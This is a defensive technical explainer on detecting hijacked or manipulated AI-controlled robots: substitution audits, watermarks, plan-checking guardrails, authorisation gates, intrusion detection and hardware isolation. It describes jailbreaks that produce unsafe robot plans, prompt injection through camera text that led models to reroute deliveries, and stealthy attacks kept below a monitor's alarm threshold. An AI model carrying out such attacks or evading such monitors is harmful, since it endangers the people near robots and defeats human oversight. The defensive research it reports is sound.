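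On 26 honest services, the audit's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When a substitute model answered 10% of requests, the audit caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. In one of the other three, the substitute was an older Qwen model of the same size, served by its own developer. The audit never caught it when it answered 10% of requests, and caught it only 7% of the time when it answered 25%. The method also needs the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), so robot owners can't use it on a closed model such as Gemini.

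A swap in the middle of a task can also be hard to detect. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) found that a model can inherit another model's identity from the conversation so far, and rob
 prompts often include the session history, which a substitute could imitate. One test in the study avoids this problem by giving the official model the same history and comparing the answers. It detected 81% of swaps for closed models and 90–100% for models that the researchers ran themselves, but it needs extra calls to the official model.

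### Why these tests miss hostile instructions

All these tests are meant to identify which model produced an answer, so they can pass a genuine model that is following an attacker's system prompt, as in the Reachy Mini experiment. An attacker could also write instructions that change the model's behaviour only for certain requests and leave its answers to the probes normal.

Making a test more reliable can even make this problem worse. *API-TAIL* counts a provider's default system prompt as a legitimate difference, because an audit that flagged every such prompt would be useless. Its test therefore tends to ignore some style changes that might reveal new instructions.

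A simpler method would be to check the instructions directly. The robot's software could compute a digest of the system prompt just before sending it and compare the digest with an approved value. This would have caught the altered Reachy Mini profile, provided the attacker couldn't also change the approved value or the checking program. It wouldn't catch instructions added later at the provider. Attestation could cover those if the provider included its own instructions in the software that the hardware measures.

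### Watermarks in robot models

A VLA outputs movements, so a test of its wording won't work. Researchers have developed hidden marks for these models, mainly so owners can prove that their model was stolen. A robot could use similar marks to check that its actions still come from the model it expects.

*A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (2026) hides a watermark in the random starting values from which a model generates its actions. A secret key determines these values, and a verifier with the key can recover traces of them from the robot's movements. The researchers tested two models on two sets of simulated tasks, for one-armed and two-armed robots. With 16 test runs, the verifier recognised the marked model every time, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The watermark changed task success by at most a few percentage points.

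Sixteen complete runs is a lot for a robot that has to check whether its next movement is safe. The watermark also comes from how the owner runs the model and requires no change to its weights. An attacker who seized the server might therefore get the key along with the model, and could then give malicious actions a valid watermark.

*Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) puts the mark in the model itself before release, as a hidden behaviour that the owner can test for. This is a backdoor, the same technique attackers use to make a model misbehave when a trigger appears. A robot maker that used a backdoor this way would have to keep the trigger secret and make sure it couldn't cause a dangerous movement.

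### Proofs of inference

Inference means running a trained model to get an answer. A proof of inference is evidence that a particular model produced a particular answer from a particular input, which neither attestation nor a fingerprint can show.

One kind of check relies on hardware. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* describes proof of execution, in which protected hardware signs a statement that a named function ran to completion on a given input and returned a given output. This takes relatively little computation but, like attestation, is only as trustworthy as the hardware and its signing key.

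A provider can also use a zero-knowledge proof to show which model produced an answer. The provider publishes a value that commits it to one set of weights without revealing them. With each answer, it sends a proof that those weights produced the answer. The robot wouldn't have to trust the server's hardware, and the chance of a false proof passing is negligible if the cryptography is sound. But producing such a proof takes far more computing than producing the answer. A provider could prove a random sample of answers afterwards, which might help an investigation but would come too late to stop a robot from moving.

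A valid proof also would not show that the input was safe. If an attacker had rewritten the system prompt in the robot's own settings, the provider could still prove that the right model had followed it.

### Which checks have researchers tried on robots?

Certificates are already common on commercial robots, although the Shark and Unitree cases show how badly companies can set them up. The watermark study tested robot models, but only in simulation. The evidence for attestation and confidential computing on model servers comes from general cloud computing, and the evidence for substitution audits comes from text models. Liu and colleagues collected 61 records of defences for robots and similar systems up to August 2026. Many of these check actions or monitor the robot while it runs, and much less work covers networks and middleware such as ROS 2.

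The overhead of confidential computing should carry over to robots fairly well, because a GPU does similar work whether its answer goes to a chat window or a robot. The detection rates of substitution audits probably won't carry over. A dishonest provider has to substitute many answers to save much money, which gives an auditor many chances to notice, but someone who wants to hurt a person with a robot might need to replace only one answer.

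### Robots may outlive their cryptography

Certificates, signed commands and attestation all depend on cryptography staying secure for the robot's working life, which could be ten years or more. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI reported that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, and wrote that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's newer post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand attacks by future quantum computers.

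Robot owners can't tell whether their machines are affected without knowing the algorithms. The statement doesn't justify switching off a robot today, but it is a good reason to ask whether the manufacturer can replace the robot's algorithms later. Some devices store the key that checks their firmware in permanent memory, so an update can't change it. Even if an update can change the key, the robot will check that update using the old algorithm, so the manufacturer has to switch algorithms before anyone can forge the old signatures.

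## How can a takeover be detected from commands and behaviour?

An attacker who seizes a cloud server can usually send commands with valid signatures, because the server holds the signing key. Detecting the takeover therefore requires examining the commands themselves and the way the robot moves. A runtime monitor is a separate program that checks commands or behaviour while the robot works, and can block a command or stop the robot. It has to run on a computer that the attacker doesn't control.

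### Message format and limits

The simplest monitor checks that each command has the right fields and that its numbers are within set limits. For a robot fetching a cup, the monitor might allow only the skills "go to", "find", "grasp" and "release", and reject any speed above 0.5 metres a second. These checks need very little computing and don't involve an AI model that someone could trick.

The monitor has to check the values that will reach the robot's controller, not the model's description of them. Liu and colleagues warn that a model's explanation can look harmless even when the coordinates, speed or grasp target have changed. Feng and colleagues point out that text filters don't check whether an action is possible or safe given the robot's joints, hardware and surroundings.

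However, an attacker who knows the limits can stay within them. Half a metre per second is a reasonable speed in an empty corridor but dangerous at the top of a staircase. To distinguish these cases, a monitor needs the robot's location and a prediction of its next action.

### Checking whole plans against written rules

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, present RoboGuard, which checks a language model's plan before the robot carries it out. It works in four steps:

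1. The robot's designer writes safety rules in ordinary language, such as a rule against harming people.
2. The robot builds a map of the places and objects around it.
3. A second language model, which never sees the user's request, applies the rules to the map. It writes the results in temporal logic, a formal notation for what must always, eventually or never happen. If a person is standing in region 3, for example, the result might be "never enter region 3".
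4. Conventional software checks the plan against these statements. If the plan breaks one, RoboGuard replaces it with behaviour that satisfies them all.

The researchers tested seven harmful tasks, including blocking an emergency exit and knocking a shelf onto someone. They wrote ten versions of each and tried them in three kinds of simulated surroundings, for a total of 210 trials per attack. The strongest prepared jailbreak produced unsafe plans in 92.3% of trials without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. RoboGuard did not block any of the safe tasks. Attackers who could see its internal state and adapt to it succeeded 5.2% of the time. On a real Jackal, a small wheeled robot, the jailbreak always worked without RoboGuard and never with it.

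These attacks were jailbreaks, but the results should partly carry over to a hijacked server, because the final check doesn't depend on why a plan is bad. But the map has to be accurate. If an attacker can remove a person from it, RoboGuard has no basis for keeping the robot away from that person.

The second model must also be out of the attacker's reach. In the experiments, both the planner and the second model were GPT-4o. If a robot used both through the same cloud account, one hijacking could compromise both. Running the second model on the robot would avoid this, but a small onboard model might perform worse. When the researchers stopped GPT-4o from reasoning step by step, the attack success rate in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

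Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, present SafeGate, which instead starts by checking the request. A language model lists possible hazards, and SafeGate then applies fixed rules to authorise the task, ask a person for more information or reject it. For an authorised task, SafeGate writes a "contract" of conditions that the robot must meet. Software checks the plan against these conditions before the robot moves, and checks them again before and after each action. If the robot violates a condition, SafeGate halts it and blocks all further actions.

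On a benchmark of 230 tasks, SafeGate accepted 92.8% of the safe tasks and none of the unsafe ones. RoboGuard accepted 39% of the unsafe tasks, far more than its own paper suggests. However, RoboGuard's original test used seven behaviours that closely matched its three rules, while the newer benchmark covered a wider range of tasks. Obi and colleagues designed both SafeGate and the benchmark.

Counting only blocked attacks can also be misleading. Given the same tasks and a safety prompt, GPT-4o accepted no unsafe tasks either, but it asked for more information on 48.2% of the safe ones, which would make a household robot very annoying to use.

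SafeGate's benchmark score provides little evidence of how well it would detect cloud hijacking, because the benchmark tested only the stages that check the request. If someone asks for a cup and a hijacked server returns a plan to drive into them, the request is harmless and should pass. The later stages would have to catch the plan, and Obi and colleagues report only qualitative results for those stages, from real-robot tests.

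A plan can also become unsafe after a monitor approves it, for example if a child walks into the robot's path. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) therefore adds continuous monitoring to the checks made before execution, but leaves tests on real robots to future work.

### AuthGuard-R: safe commands that nobody authorised

A plan can follow every safety rule and still do something nobody asked for. *AuthGuard-R*, published in September 2026, calls this "safety-compliant mission hijacking". In its main example, a hospital operator asks a robot to take a package of medicine to Nurse Station 101. A printed notice says that Station 101 is closed and that all packages should go to Station 103, so the model changes the destination. The new route avoids collisions and stays within the speed limit, so a safety check approves it, and the medicine goes to the wrong station.

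A hijacked server could change the destination without needing a notice. It could also make the robot pick up a different object, photograph a private office or wait forever, all without breaking a physical safety rule.

The proposed defence puts two gates between the model and the robot's controller, and the robot performs only actions that pass both. The safety gate checks whether an action is physically safe in the current situation. The authorisation gate checks whether the action falls within a mission that the operator has signed.

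To create the mission, software turns the operator's request into a structured list of permissions, which the operator confirms and signs. The list covers the robot's identity, the allowed actions, objects and places, numerical limits and an expiry time. The authorisation gate then checks each action that the model proposes:

- The signature is valid, and the mission has not expired or already been completed or revoked.
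- The mission is for this robot.
- The action, object, place and numbers are all within the mission.
- Each important detail comes from a permitted source. Text that the camera reads can't replace the destination that the operator signed.
- Any extra approvals are in place. Entering a restricted area might require a supervisor's signature as well.

The gate follows fixed rules and refuses an action if any information is missing. If Station 101 really is closed, the operator can sign a new mission. This works against a hijacked cloud only if the operator's signing key is kept off the cloud server.

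The researchers first wrote eleven unauthorised but physically safe actions and seven legitimate ones. A safety gate alone accepted all eleven unauthorised actions. The two gates together rejected all eleven and accepted all seven legitimate actions.

Two language models acting as planners then received false instructions through channels such as simulated camera text and audio transcripts. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the instructions in 23 of 120 trials, and Qwen2.5 7B in 86 of 120. The authorisation gate rejected all 109 resulting actions.

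| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Detection, hand-written actions | 11 of 11 rejected |
| Detection, actions from the two models | 109 of 109 rejected |
| False alarms | 0 of 7 legitimate actions rejected |
| Delay | No measurement, only a formula |

The perfect detection score is less impressive than it looks because each attack changed something that the mission specified, and simple software should detect when an action doesn't match a list. An early mistake is more informative because it shows that the gate can enforce only the conditions written into the mission. The researchers meant to let the robot return to base only when its battery was low, but forgot to include this condition, so the gate accepted an unauthorised return. It rejected the same action once they had added the condition.

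The false-alarm figure is very uncertain because it rests on only seven actions. Even if the gate wrongly refused 35% of legitimate actions, it would accept seven in a row about 5% of the time (0.65^7 ≈ 0.05). In a real home or hospital, false alarms would probably come from missions that were too narrow, such as one naming a corridor that turned out to be blocked.

The delay formula adds the time to convert the model's output into a standard form, verify the signature, check the mission, obtain approvals, write a log entry and run the safety gate. The signature check can happen once per mission, but most of the other steps repeat for every action. The software steps should be quick compared with a cloud query that takes several seconds, but waiting for a supervisor could take minutes.

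The researchers have not yet tested the system in a robot simulator or with ROS 2. It relies on the robot's estimate of its own position, so it could approve an action in Room 103 if that estimate wrongly placed the robot in Room 101. An attacker with root access could bypass both gates by sending commands directly to the motors. The design works better for plans than for VLAs, because a VLA outputs chunks of joint movements, which don't name a room or object that the gate could look up.

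### Looking for intruders in network traffic

Intrusion detection software looks for signs of an attack in a computer's activity, such as a flood of messages or an unfamiliar program. In *ROSpace*, Puccetti, Nardi and colleagues (2024) created a dataset called ROSPaCe for training such software on ROS 2. They recorded a camera system for tram carriages, which uses ROS 2 but isn't a moving robot. Over four days they alternated normal operation with six kinds of attack, and collected 30 million data points from the network, Linux and ROS 2. Two of the attacks gathered information about the system, and the other four were meant to overload or crash it.

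XGBoost, a common machine-learning method, classified 99.6% of the data points correctly. However, 78% of the data points came from attacks, so labelling every point an attack would have been 78% accurate. Floods also produce far more data points than brief attacks, so they affect the overall accuracy much more.

The researchers therefore ran a stricter test, which allowed one false alarm per 10,000 normal data points. They counted how many attack runs the software detected at all and measured how long detection took.

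| Attack | Runs detected | Average time to detection |
|---|---|---|
| Network flood, first tool | 65 of 105 | 13.1 seconds |
| Network flood, second tool | 8 of 8 | 0.2 seconds |
| Scan to identify the operating system | 160 of 162 | 6.7 seconds |
| Crashing a ROS 2 program | 3 of 40 | 0.05 seconds |
| Listing the ROS 2 programs | 5 of 78 | 5.6 seconds |
| Redirecting ROS 2 messages | 2 of 78 | 20.1 seconds |

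The times cover only the runs that the software detected. It detected only 10 of the 196 runs that used ROS 2-specific attacks, although its overall accuracy looked nearly perfect. Puccetti and colleagues point out that these attacks were short and left few examples to learn from. Even the strict limit on false alarms would allow about 650 of them over the dataset's 6.5 million normal data points.

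Attacks are also much rarer in ordinary use. *Securing Swarms* (2025) combines ROSPaCe with data from an industrial water-tank testbed, in which 93% of the data points are normal. When attacks are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber real ones.

A walking robot makes detection harder because its network traffic changes as it moves. According to *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), detectors reach 97–99% accuracy on general ROS 2 and connected-device traffic, but the datasets are built on the assumption that normal traffic stays roughly the same. When a robot dog changes from walking to trotting, a detector with a fixed baseline may raise a false alarm. The detector also has to be fast, because one trotting cycle takes about half a second and it would need to notice an attack within a fraction of that to prevent a fall.

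None of the six ROSPaCe attacks resembles a hijacked server sending the wrong destination. The command "go to the bedroom" produces about as much traffic as "go to the kitchen", and both come from the same address. Traffic monitoring is more likely to help earlier, when an intruder scans the network, or later, when a compromised robot contacts an unfamiliar server.

Few of the records Liu and colleagues collected cover this part of the system. Middleware, networks and external services appear in 6 of the 58 attack records and only 2 of the 61 defence records, while 46 defence records cover the interface that turns decisions into actions. These counts show how much attention researchers have given each part of the system, not how risky it is.

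### Comparing movement with a physical model

A robot's movement can reveal an attack that leaves the robot's messages looking normal. If the wheels turn at a known speed for a tenth of a second, the robot should move a predictable distance. *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots* (2017) applies this idea in software that predicts the robot's next state from the planned commands and compares the prediction with the sensor readings. A large difference may mean that someone has altered the readings, or the commands on their way to the motors.

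Comparing a robot's movement with its commands is useful against a local permission attack in which a program changes motor commands after the other checks have approved them. But this comparison won't detect a hijacked server by itself, because if the server orders the robot into the wrong room and the robot goes there, the movement matches the command. To catch this, the monitor has to compare the movement with a route that is based on the owner's request and doesn't come from the hijacked server.

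A monitor can also check whether the robot stays within a safe range. *Monitoring autonomous persistent surveillance missions using invariance* (2026) calculates a set of acceptable states in advance from a model of the robot's motion and its operating limits. While the robot works, the monitor only has to check that the robot's measured state is still in the set.

For VLAs, *ActFovea* (2026) checks each chunk of actions before the robot performs it. It compares the chunk with the robot's recent actions, its joint positions and the way the camera view should change as the robot moves. It looks for problems such as one old image repeating during movement, or a smooth drift added to the model's actions. A monitor like this could run on the robot and check chunks from a policy server that the owner doesn't fully trust. It wouldn't catch changes an attacker made after the check.

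Some harmful behaviour may look normal. *TMT* (2026) deals with VLAs that contain a backdoor, and requires a detector to distinguish triggered from normal behaviour even when both involve the same actions. For instance, picking up a knife is normal when someone is cooking, so the movement alone may not be enough to raise an alarm.

### Adding up small deviations

Real robots never move exactly as predicted, because wheels slip and sensors are noisy. A monitor that raised an alarm at every small difference would be useless, but one that waited for a large difference could miss a slow, steady attack. The cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, deals with this by adding up deviations over time:

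S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + r_t − k)

Here *r_t* is the size of the deviation at check *t*, and *k* is an allowance for normal error. *S_t* is the running total, which starts at zero and can't go below it. The monitor raises an alarm when *S_t* exceeds a threshold, *h*.

*A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that the subtracted constant stops the total from growing steadily when there is no attack. The detector restarts after each alarm. *Unmasking Stealthy Attacks on Nonlinear DAE Models of Power Grids* (2025) notes that this method is more sensitive to small, persistent deviations than testing one reading at a time.

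Suppose a monitor predicts where a robot will be a tenth of a second later, then measures the prediction error in centimetres. At each check, it adds the error minus *k* = 0.5 to a running total, and it raises an alarm when the total reaches *h* = 6. Normally the error averages 0.3 centimetres, so the total keeps falling back towards zero. If an attacker's interference raises the average error to 1.1 centimetres, the total grows by about 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6 per check. It reaches 6 after about 10 checks, which takes about one second at 10 checks a second.

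A simple monitor that reacted only to errors above 3 centimetres might never detect this attack. But one second is still a long time when a robot is near a person, because at a walking speed of 1 metre a second the robot would travel about a metre before the alarm.

Lowering *h* would make the alarm faster but also cause more false alarms, a trade-off that *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) describes for detectors in general. A monitor that checks 10 times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check would cause 36 false alarms an hour. If each one stopped the robot, the owner would probably soon switch the monitor off. Limiting false alarms to one a day would require a rate of about one in 864,000 checks.

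The designer can choose the threshold to suit an acceptable false-alarm rate. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) gives a method for this and studies "zero-alarm attacks", in which the attacker keeps the deviations small enough to avoid an alarm. In the example, if an attacker kept the error at 0.5 centimetres per check, the total would never grow. If every error pushed the robot the same way, it would drift 5 centimetres a second, or 3 metres a minute. A second check on the robot's distance from its approved route would catch the drift much sooner.

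A detector is better judged by how much damage an attacker can do without setting off the alarm than by its accuracy. *Stealthy Sensor Attacks on IoT-Enabled Model Predictive Control of Perishable-Goods Production* describes earlier work by Urbina and colleagues, who argued for comparing detectors this way at a fixed false-alarm rate. On industrial testbeds, they preferred detectors that take past readings into account, such as CUSUM, to ones that judge each reading alone.

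The table applies the different monitors to a robot that someone has asked to take a cup to the kitchen.

| What the attacker does | What should notice | Why other monitors may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Orders three times the maximum speed from a hijacked server | Message limits | The traffic looks normal, and the robot moves as ordered |
| Sends the cup to the bedroom from a hijacked server | A signed mission | The plan is physically safe |
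| Plans a route through a person from a hijacked server | A plan check, if the map shows the person | Each message is within its limits |
| Changes the motor commands from a program on the robot | A physical model | The plan and the cloud traffic are unchanged |
| Does the same, and also sends false sensor readings | A sensor outside the robot | The false readings can match the physical model |

### When the robot's own reports are false

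*Seeing is Not Believing* shows that telemetry from a compromised robot can be false even when encryption and authentication protect it in transit to the operator. The study assumes that whoever checks the telemetry has no independent, trusted sensor watching the robot, so adding one is the obvious remedy.

In a warehouse, a ceiling camera could record where each robot is, and a separate computer could compare that position with the robot's reports. If the robot reported standing at its charger while the camera showed it in an aisle, the operator would know that at least one of the two, the report or the camera, was wrong. Checking only whether the robot is moving, which room it is in and whether its arm is raised would expose many false reports.

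The sensor has to be independent of the robot's main computer. A second camera plugged into the same computer adds little, because an attacker with root access could alter both video streams. The outside camera should also have its own login and, if possible, its own network connection, so that one stolen password doesn't give an attacker access to both the robot and the camera.

The clocks need to agree too. If they were half a second apart, a robot moving at 1 metre a second would appear 50 centimetres out of place, which could set off a false alarm. The monitor should allow for normal timing errors, and it could use CUSUM to find persistent differences.

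Sensors of different kinds are harder to fool at once than several of the same kind. Juraj Janosik of the security company ESET argues in Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* that no single sensor should determine a physical action. He recommends checking cameras against laser scanners, radar and telemetry, and treating a conflict between them as a reason for caution. For example, a poster of an empty corridor might fool a camera, but a laser scanner would measure a flat surface in front of the robot.

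A ceiling camera is less attractive in a home, where the owner may not want another device recording the family. An alternative is a small monitor inside the robot with its own processor, battery and simple sensors, which could measure acceleration and the current flowing to the motors. The monitor could raise an alarm if the telemetry showed a still arm while the motors were drawing a lot of current.

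The separate battery matters because an attacker with root may be able to shut down the main computer or cut power to attached devices. The monitor could then keep recording and detect that the main computer had gone silent. It should also refuse software updates from the main computer, because an attacker could otherwise use one to replace the monitor's software. The extra hardware adds cost and can break, but the monitor's software can be much smaller than the robot's, which makes it easier to inspect for flaws.

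After an alarm, an owner also needs reliable records to work out what happened. An attacker with root access could delete or edit an ordinary log. A tamper-evident log doesn't prevent this, but it makes the changes visible. *AuthGuard-R* proposes a log in which each entry includes a digest computed from its contents and the previous entry's digest. If someone changes entry 200 in a log of 500 entries, its digest no longer matches the one used in entry 201.

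An attacker who controlled the whole log could change an entry and recalculate every later digest, so the robot must regularly send the latest digest to a separate service that the attacker can't edit. If it did this every ten minutes, the attacker could rewrite up to ten minutes of entries without leaving a mismatch. A robot doing dangerous work could send a digest after every sensitive action.

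Each log entry should record the proposed action, the time, the gate's decision and the reason for it, and the source of the important details. An investigator could then see whether a changed destination came from the operator, the camera or the model. Because a compromised robot can write false entries, the outside camera or separate monitor should keep its own log for comparison. These logs may show where people were and what they were doing, so the owner should encrypt them and keep only what an investigation would need.

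## How can a robot's software be divided so that one break-in does not reach the motors?

Engineers contain a break-in mainly by giving each program only the permissions its task needs, a rule called least privilege. A flaw in the Wi-Fi program then gives an attacker control of the Wi-Fi settings, but not of the wheels. Engineers can enforce the rule with software alone or with separate hardware, and stronger barriers usually require more money or effort. No barrier stops a harmful command that arrives by a permitted route, so the robot still needs monitors that check plans and movements.

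### Five programs on a delivery robot

Suppose a small robot delivers parcels inside an office building. It runs five programs, and its designer has written down what each one needs.

| Program | May read | May write | May start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi set-up | Set-up messages from the owner's phone | Network settings | The network service |
| Cloud client | Camera images and status reports | Plans for the planner | Nothing |
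| Camera | The camera | Images | Nothing |
| Planner | Plans, images and the map | Speed and steering requests | Nothing |
| Motor control | Speed and steering requests, wheel sensors | The motors, status reports | Nothing |

Only motor control can write to the motors, and only the planner can send requests to motor control. The last column matters because an attacker who gets into one program usually wants to start another, such as a command line.

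If the Wi-Fi program has a command injection flaw like the one in UniPwn, what an attacker can reach also depends on how the designer set up the other four programs.

| What the attacker tries | If all five programs run as root | If each program is confined |
|---|---|---|
| Drive the wheels | Works | Fails |
| Watch through the camera | Works | Fails |
| Copy the robot's key for the cloud service | Works | Fails |
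| Install a program that survives a restart | Works | Fails, unless the network settings can name a program to run |
| Move the robot to the attacker's own Wi-Fi | Works | Works |
| Cut the robot off from the cloud | Works | Works |

The confined attacker can still do some harm. They can get between the robot and its cloud model by moving the robot to another Wi-Fi network, so the cloud client has to check the server's certificate. They can also look for a second flaw to escape the confinement.

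Confinement protects less against cloud hijacking, because a hijacked server can send the robot to the wrong floor while the cloud client, the planner and motor control all act within their permissions. Confinement does help if the server sends code instead of a plan, because the code gets only the cloud client's permissions. LeRobot's client lacks this protection, since one program both communicates with the server and commands the motors. Splitting it into two programs would put a barrier between the server connection and the motor commands.

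### User accounts and mandatory rules

Linux can run each program under its own user account and let each file's owner decide which accounts may read or change it. Linux also treats devices as files, so the most important rule on the delivery robot is that only motor control's account may open the motors' device files. Changing network settings normally requires root, but Linux can grant a program that permission without the rest of root's powers.

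A program running as root can ignore ordinary file permissions. Linux tools such as AppArmor and SELinux prevent much of this with mandatory access rules. The kernel checks each action against the rules for that program, and a confined program can't change its own rules even if it runs as root.

These measures would have limited the damage from UniPwn, since its commands would have run with only the set-up service's rights. They don't stop an attacker who exploits a flaw in the kernel, because the kernel enforces the rules.

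Separate accounts add almost no delay, since Linux checks permissions anyway when a program opens a file. Mandatory rules add another check, but their main drawback is the engineering time they take, because someone has to list everything each program legitimately does. A forgotten entry can stop the robot from working.

### Containers and their shared kernel

A container gives a program its own view of the computer's files, network and running programs. It can also limit how much memory and processor time the program uses. An attacker who breaks into the camera's container sees the camera's files and little else, and can't slow the planner by using up all the memory.

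All the containers on a computer share one Linux kernel, so an attacker can use some kernel flaws to escape from any of them. Developers can also weaken a container by giving it broad access to the robot's hardware, which is tempting because robot programs need so many devices. If a container can open every device, an attacker who breaks into it can reach the motors.

Dividing the software into containers adds little delay. *A Containerized Microservice Architecture for a ROS 2 Autonomous Driving Software* (2024) compared software running directly on a computer, in one container and in several. In a ROS 2 benchmark with an object-detection program, the differences in delay were minimal. Jitter, the variation in timing from one message to the next, fell in almost all cases. At 10 images a second, it fell by 8–10% in one set of tests and 30–31% in another. However, these tests used camera images,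 and a motor controller that runs 1,000 times a second can tolerate much less delay and jitter.

### ROS 2's own security

The delivery robot also needs rules about which messages each program may send. ROS 2 sorts messages into named topics. By default, messages are sent in plain text, and any program that can reach the network can read or publish them. ROS 2's security tools, SROS2, give each program a certificate and a permission file that lists the topics it may use. Both are signed by an authority that the robot's owner controls. With these tools enabled, ROS 2 also encrypts the messages.

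On the delivery robot, the planner would have permission to publish speed requests and the Wi-Fi program would not. *SoK: Cybersecurity Assessment of Humanoid Ecosystem* (2025) recommends these features for humanoids, to keep intruders away from topics that control movement. The same features would probably have stopped attackers from using the Go2 flaw that let anyone on the local network send the robot a program.

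The owner has to switch this protection on. ROS 2's *Setting up security* also says to set the strategy to "Enforce". Without that setting, a program with no security files can start unprotected. Canonical's *ROS 2 Humble security, a tour of the new and improved features* explains that programs can share an "enclave", meaning one identity and one set of access rules. Putting all five programs in one enclave would be convenient but would let the Wi-Fi program publish speed requests.

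According to *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, managing the settings and certificates is so burdensome that teams often give up on security entirely. Others configure only part of it and believe they are protected.

Even a correct configuration has limits. *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* (2023) points out that ROS 2's security doesn't protect against an attacker with privileged access to the computer. Root access lets the attacker read and use the planner's secret key. In *Supply Chain Exploitation of Secure ROS 2 Systems*, Sakib, Martinez and colleagues (2025) showed on a small autonomous vehicle that the other programs accept an attacker with stolen credentials as genuine. An attacker inside the camera program can publish false images without stealing credentials, because that program already has permission to publish images.

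### Four flaws from 2022

The best-known analysis of these tools is now several years old. Deng, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2*, built a formal model of how ROS 2 programs communicate and used software to search it for states that broke six security requirements. They found four flaws in the three versions they examined:

- A robot could go on using an old permission file after the owner had issued a stricter one, because the signature on the old file was still valid.
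- A program loaded its permissions only when it started, so one that refused to restart kept its old permissions.
- The default settings signed some messages without encrypting them, which revealed which programs were communicating.
- Official example projects came with permission files that listed more than each robot needed to know, and developers copied them.

The study assumes that an attacker fully controls one robot in a group. In a simulated airport, a cleaning robot kept its permissions from earlier jobs until it could operate doors in every cleaning area, then closed them on the other robots. The researchers also tested three physical TurtleBot robots that took directions from a cloud server. The malicious robot sent false positions for another robot, so the server planned a bad route for it. The victim crashed into walls and other robots when its own obstacle avoidance was off,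 and stopped when it was on.

ROS 2's developers acknowledged the findings and added instructions for cancelling certificates by hand. Canonical says that since the Humble version of 2022, an owner can give each enclave a certificate revocation list, which names certificates that programs should no longer trust. This deals with the old permission files if the owner cancels the matching certificate and gets the new list to every robot. It is less clear whether the list helps with a program that will not restart.

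ROS 2 can now also use the messaging system Zenoh instead of DDS. ROS Index's *zenoh_security_tools* describes a program, last updated in August 2026, that generates Zenoh's security settings from the same SROS2 policies. The 2022 results don't automatically apply to Zenoh, since two of the flaws came from how ROS 2 worked with DDS. However, the conversion would not narrow an overly broad policy.

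The flaws are also less serious inside a single robot with confined programs. To swap a permission file, an attacker needs the right to change which file ROS 2 loads. An attacker who has taken over the Wi-Fi program doesn't have that right if another account owns those files and settings.

Deng and colleagues measured processor use of 42.5% and 45.2% for two typical TurtleBot tasks, and SROS2 did not raise it significantly. Their proposed replacement raised it to 62.9% and 72.3% and added about 4 milliseconds to each message. That delay is acceptable between a robot and a cloud server, but it would be far too long inside a control loop that repeats every millisecond.

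### Virtual machines under a hypervisor

A hypervisor is a layer of software that divides one computer into several virtual machines and runs beneath their separate operating systems. A static partitioning hypervisor, the kind best suited to motor control, assigns each virtual machine a fixed set of processor cores, memory and devices when the system starts. If Linux runs in one virtual machine and the motor control software runs in another, an attacker with root access to Linux can't read or change the motor control software's memory.

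*Jiao* (Yen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides a robot's computer into three parts. One runs Linux, ROS 2 and the owner's applications, and another runs motor control. The third, the Safe IO Cell, controls the circuits that enable the motors, apply the brakes and trigger an emergency stop. It checks that the other parts are still responding and that commands stay within set limits. If it cuts power to the motors, the other parts cannot override it, and a person has to approve a restart.

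The Linux part must still send messages to motor control, for example to change how hard an arm may push. Each message carries a checksum, a sequence number and a timestamp, which catch accidental damage and late or repeated messages. They don't stop an attacker with root on Linux, who could calculate a correct checksum for a harmful message because the calculation needs no secret. The fixed limits in the Safe IO Cell are the better defence against that attacker. A flaw in the hypervisor could also remove the barrier between Linux and motor control.

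Measurements from this system suggest that isolation does not break real-time control. Engineers often object that it will, because a motor controller may have to act every millisecond and each extra layer could make it late. Yen and colleagues recorded ten minutes of commands to a six-joint arm whose controller ran 1,000 times a second, first with the ordinary workload on a shared system and then with the parts separated.

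| Timing error per cycle | Shared system | Separated parts |
|---|---|---|
| 99% of cycles within | 69.0 microseconds | 7.8 microseconds |
| Largest error | 321.5 microseconds | 32.8 microseconds |
| Cycles more than 50 microseconds off | 2.04% | 0% |

Isolation helped because the camera software could no longer compete with motor control for processor cores and memory. The result covers only one arm and one kind of workload, and even the shared system never missed a whole cycle. The researchers tested only timing and did not attack the system or deliberately corrupt its messages, so the study is weak evidence that this hypervisor is secure, though it is good evidence that a hypervisor can be fast enough.

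### Protected processor areas

Many robot processors have a built-in protected area, similar to the trusted execution environments in cloud servers but smaller. ARM's TrustZone divides the processor's work into a secure and a non-secure side. Linux runs on the non-secure side, and the hardware blocks it from memory and devices that belong to the secure side. Even an attacker with root on Linux can't get past this barrier without a flaw in the secure software or the chip.

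Such areas usually protect keys. *Ringmaster* (Habeeb, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses one to keep a drone flying after an attacker has taken over Linux. The drone's route planner runs on the secure side, which also controls the laser scanner and the cable to the autopilot. A small secure operating system with its own timer controls when Linux runs, so Linux can't use up all the processor time. When the planner needs the network, it leaves a request for Linux in shared memory and continues without waiting for an answer.

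In the test, an obstacle appeared on the drone's route. When the drone used an ordinary Linux planner, an attacker could stop it from avoiding the obstacle by shutting the planner down. The researchers could not make the drone hit the obstacle when it used the protected planner, even by crashing Linux. The secure operating system has about 28,000 lines of code, compared with nearly 40 million for Linux, so engineers have much less to check for flaws.

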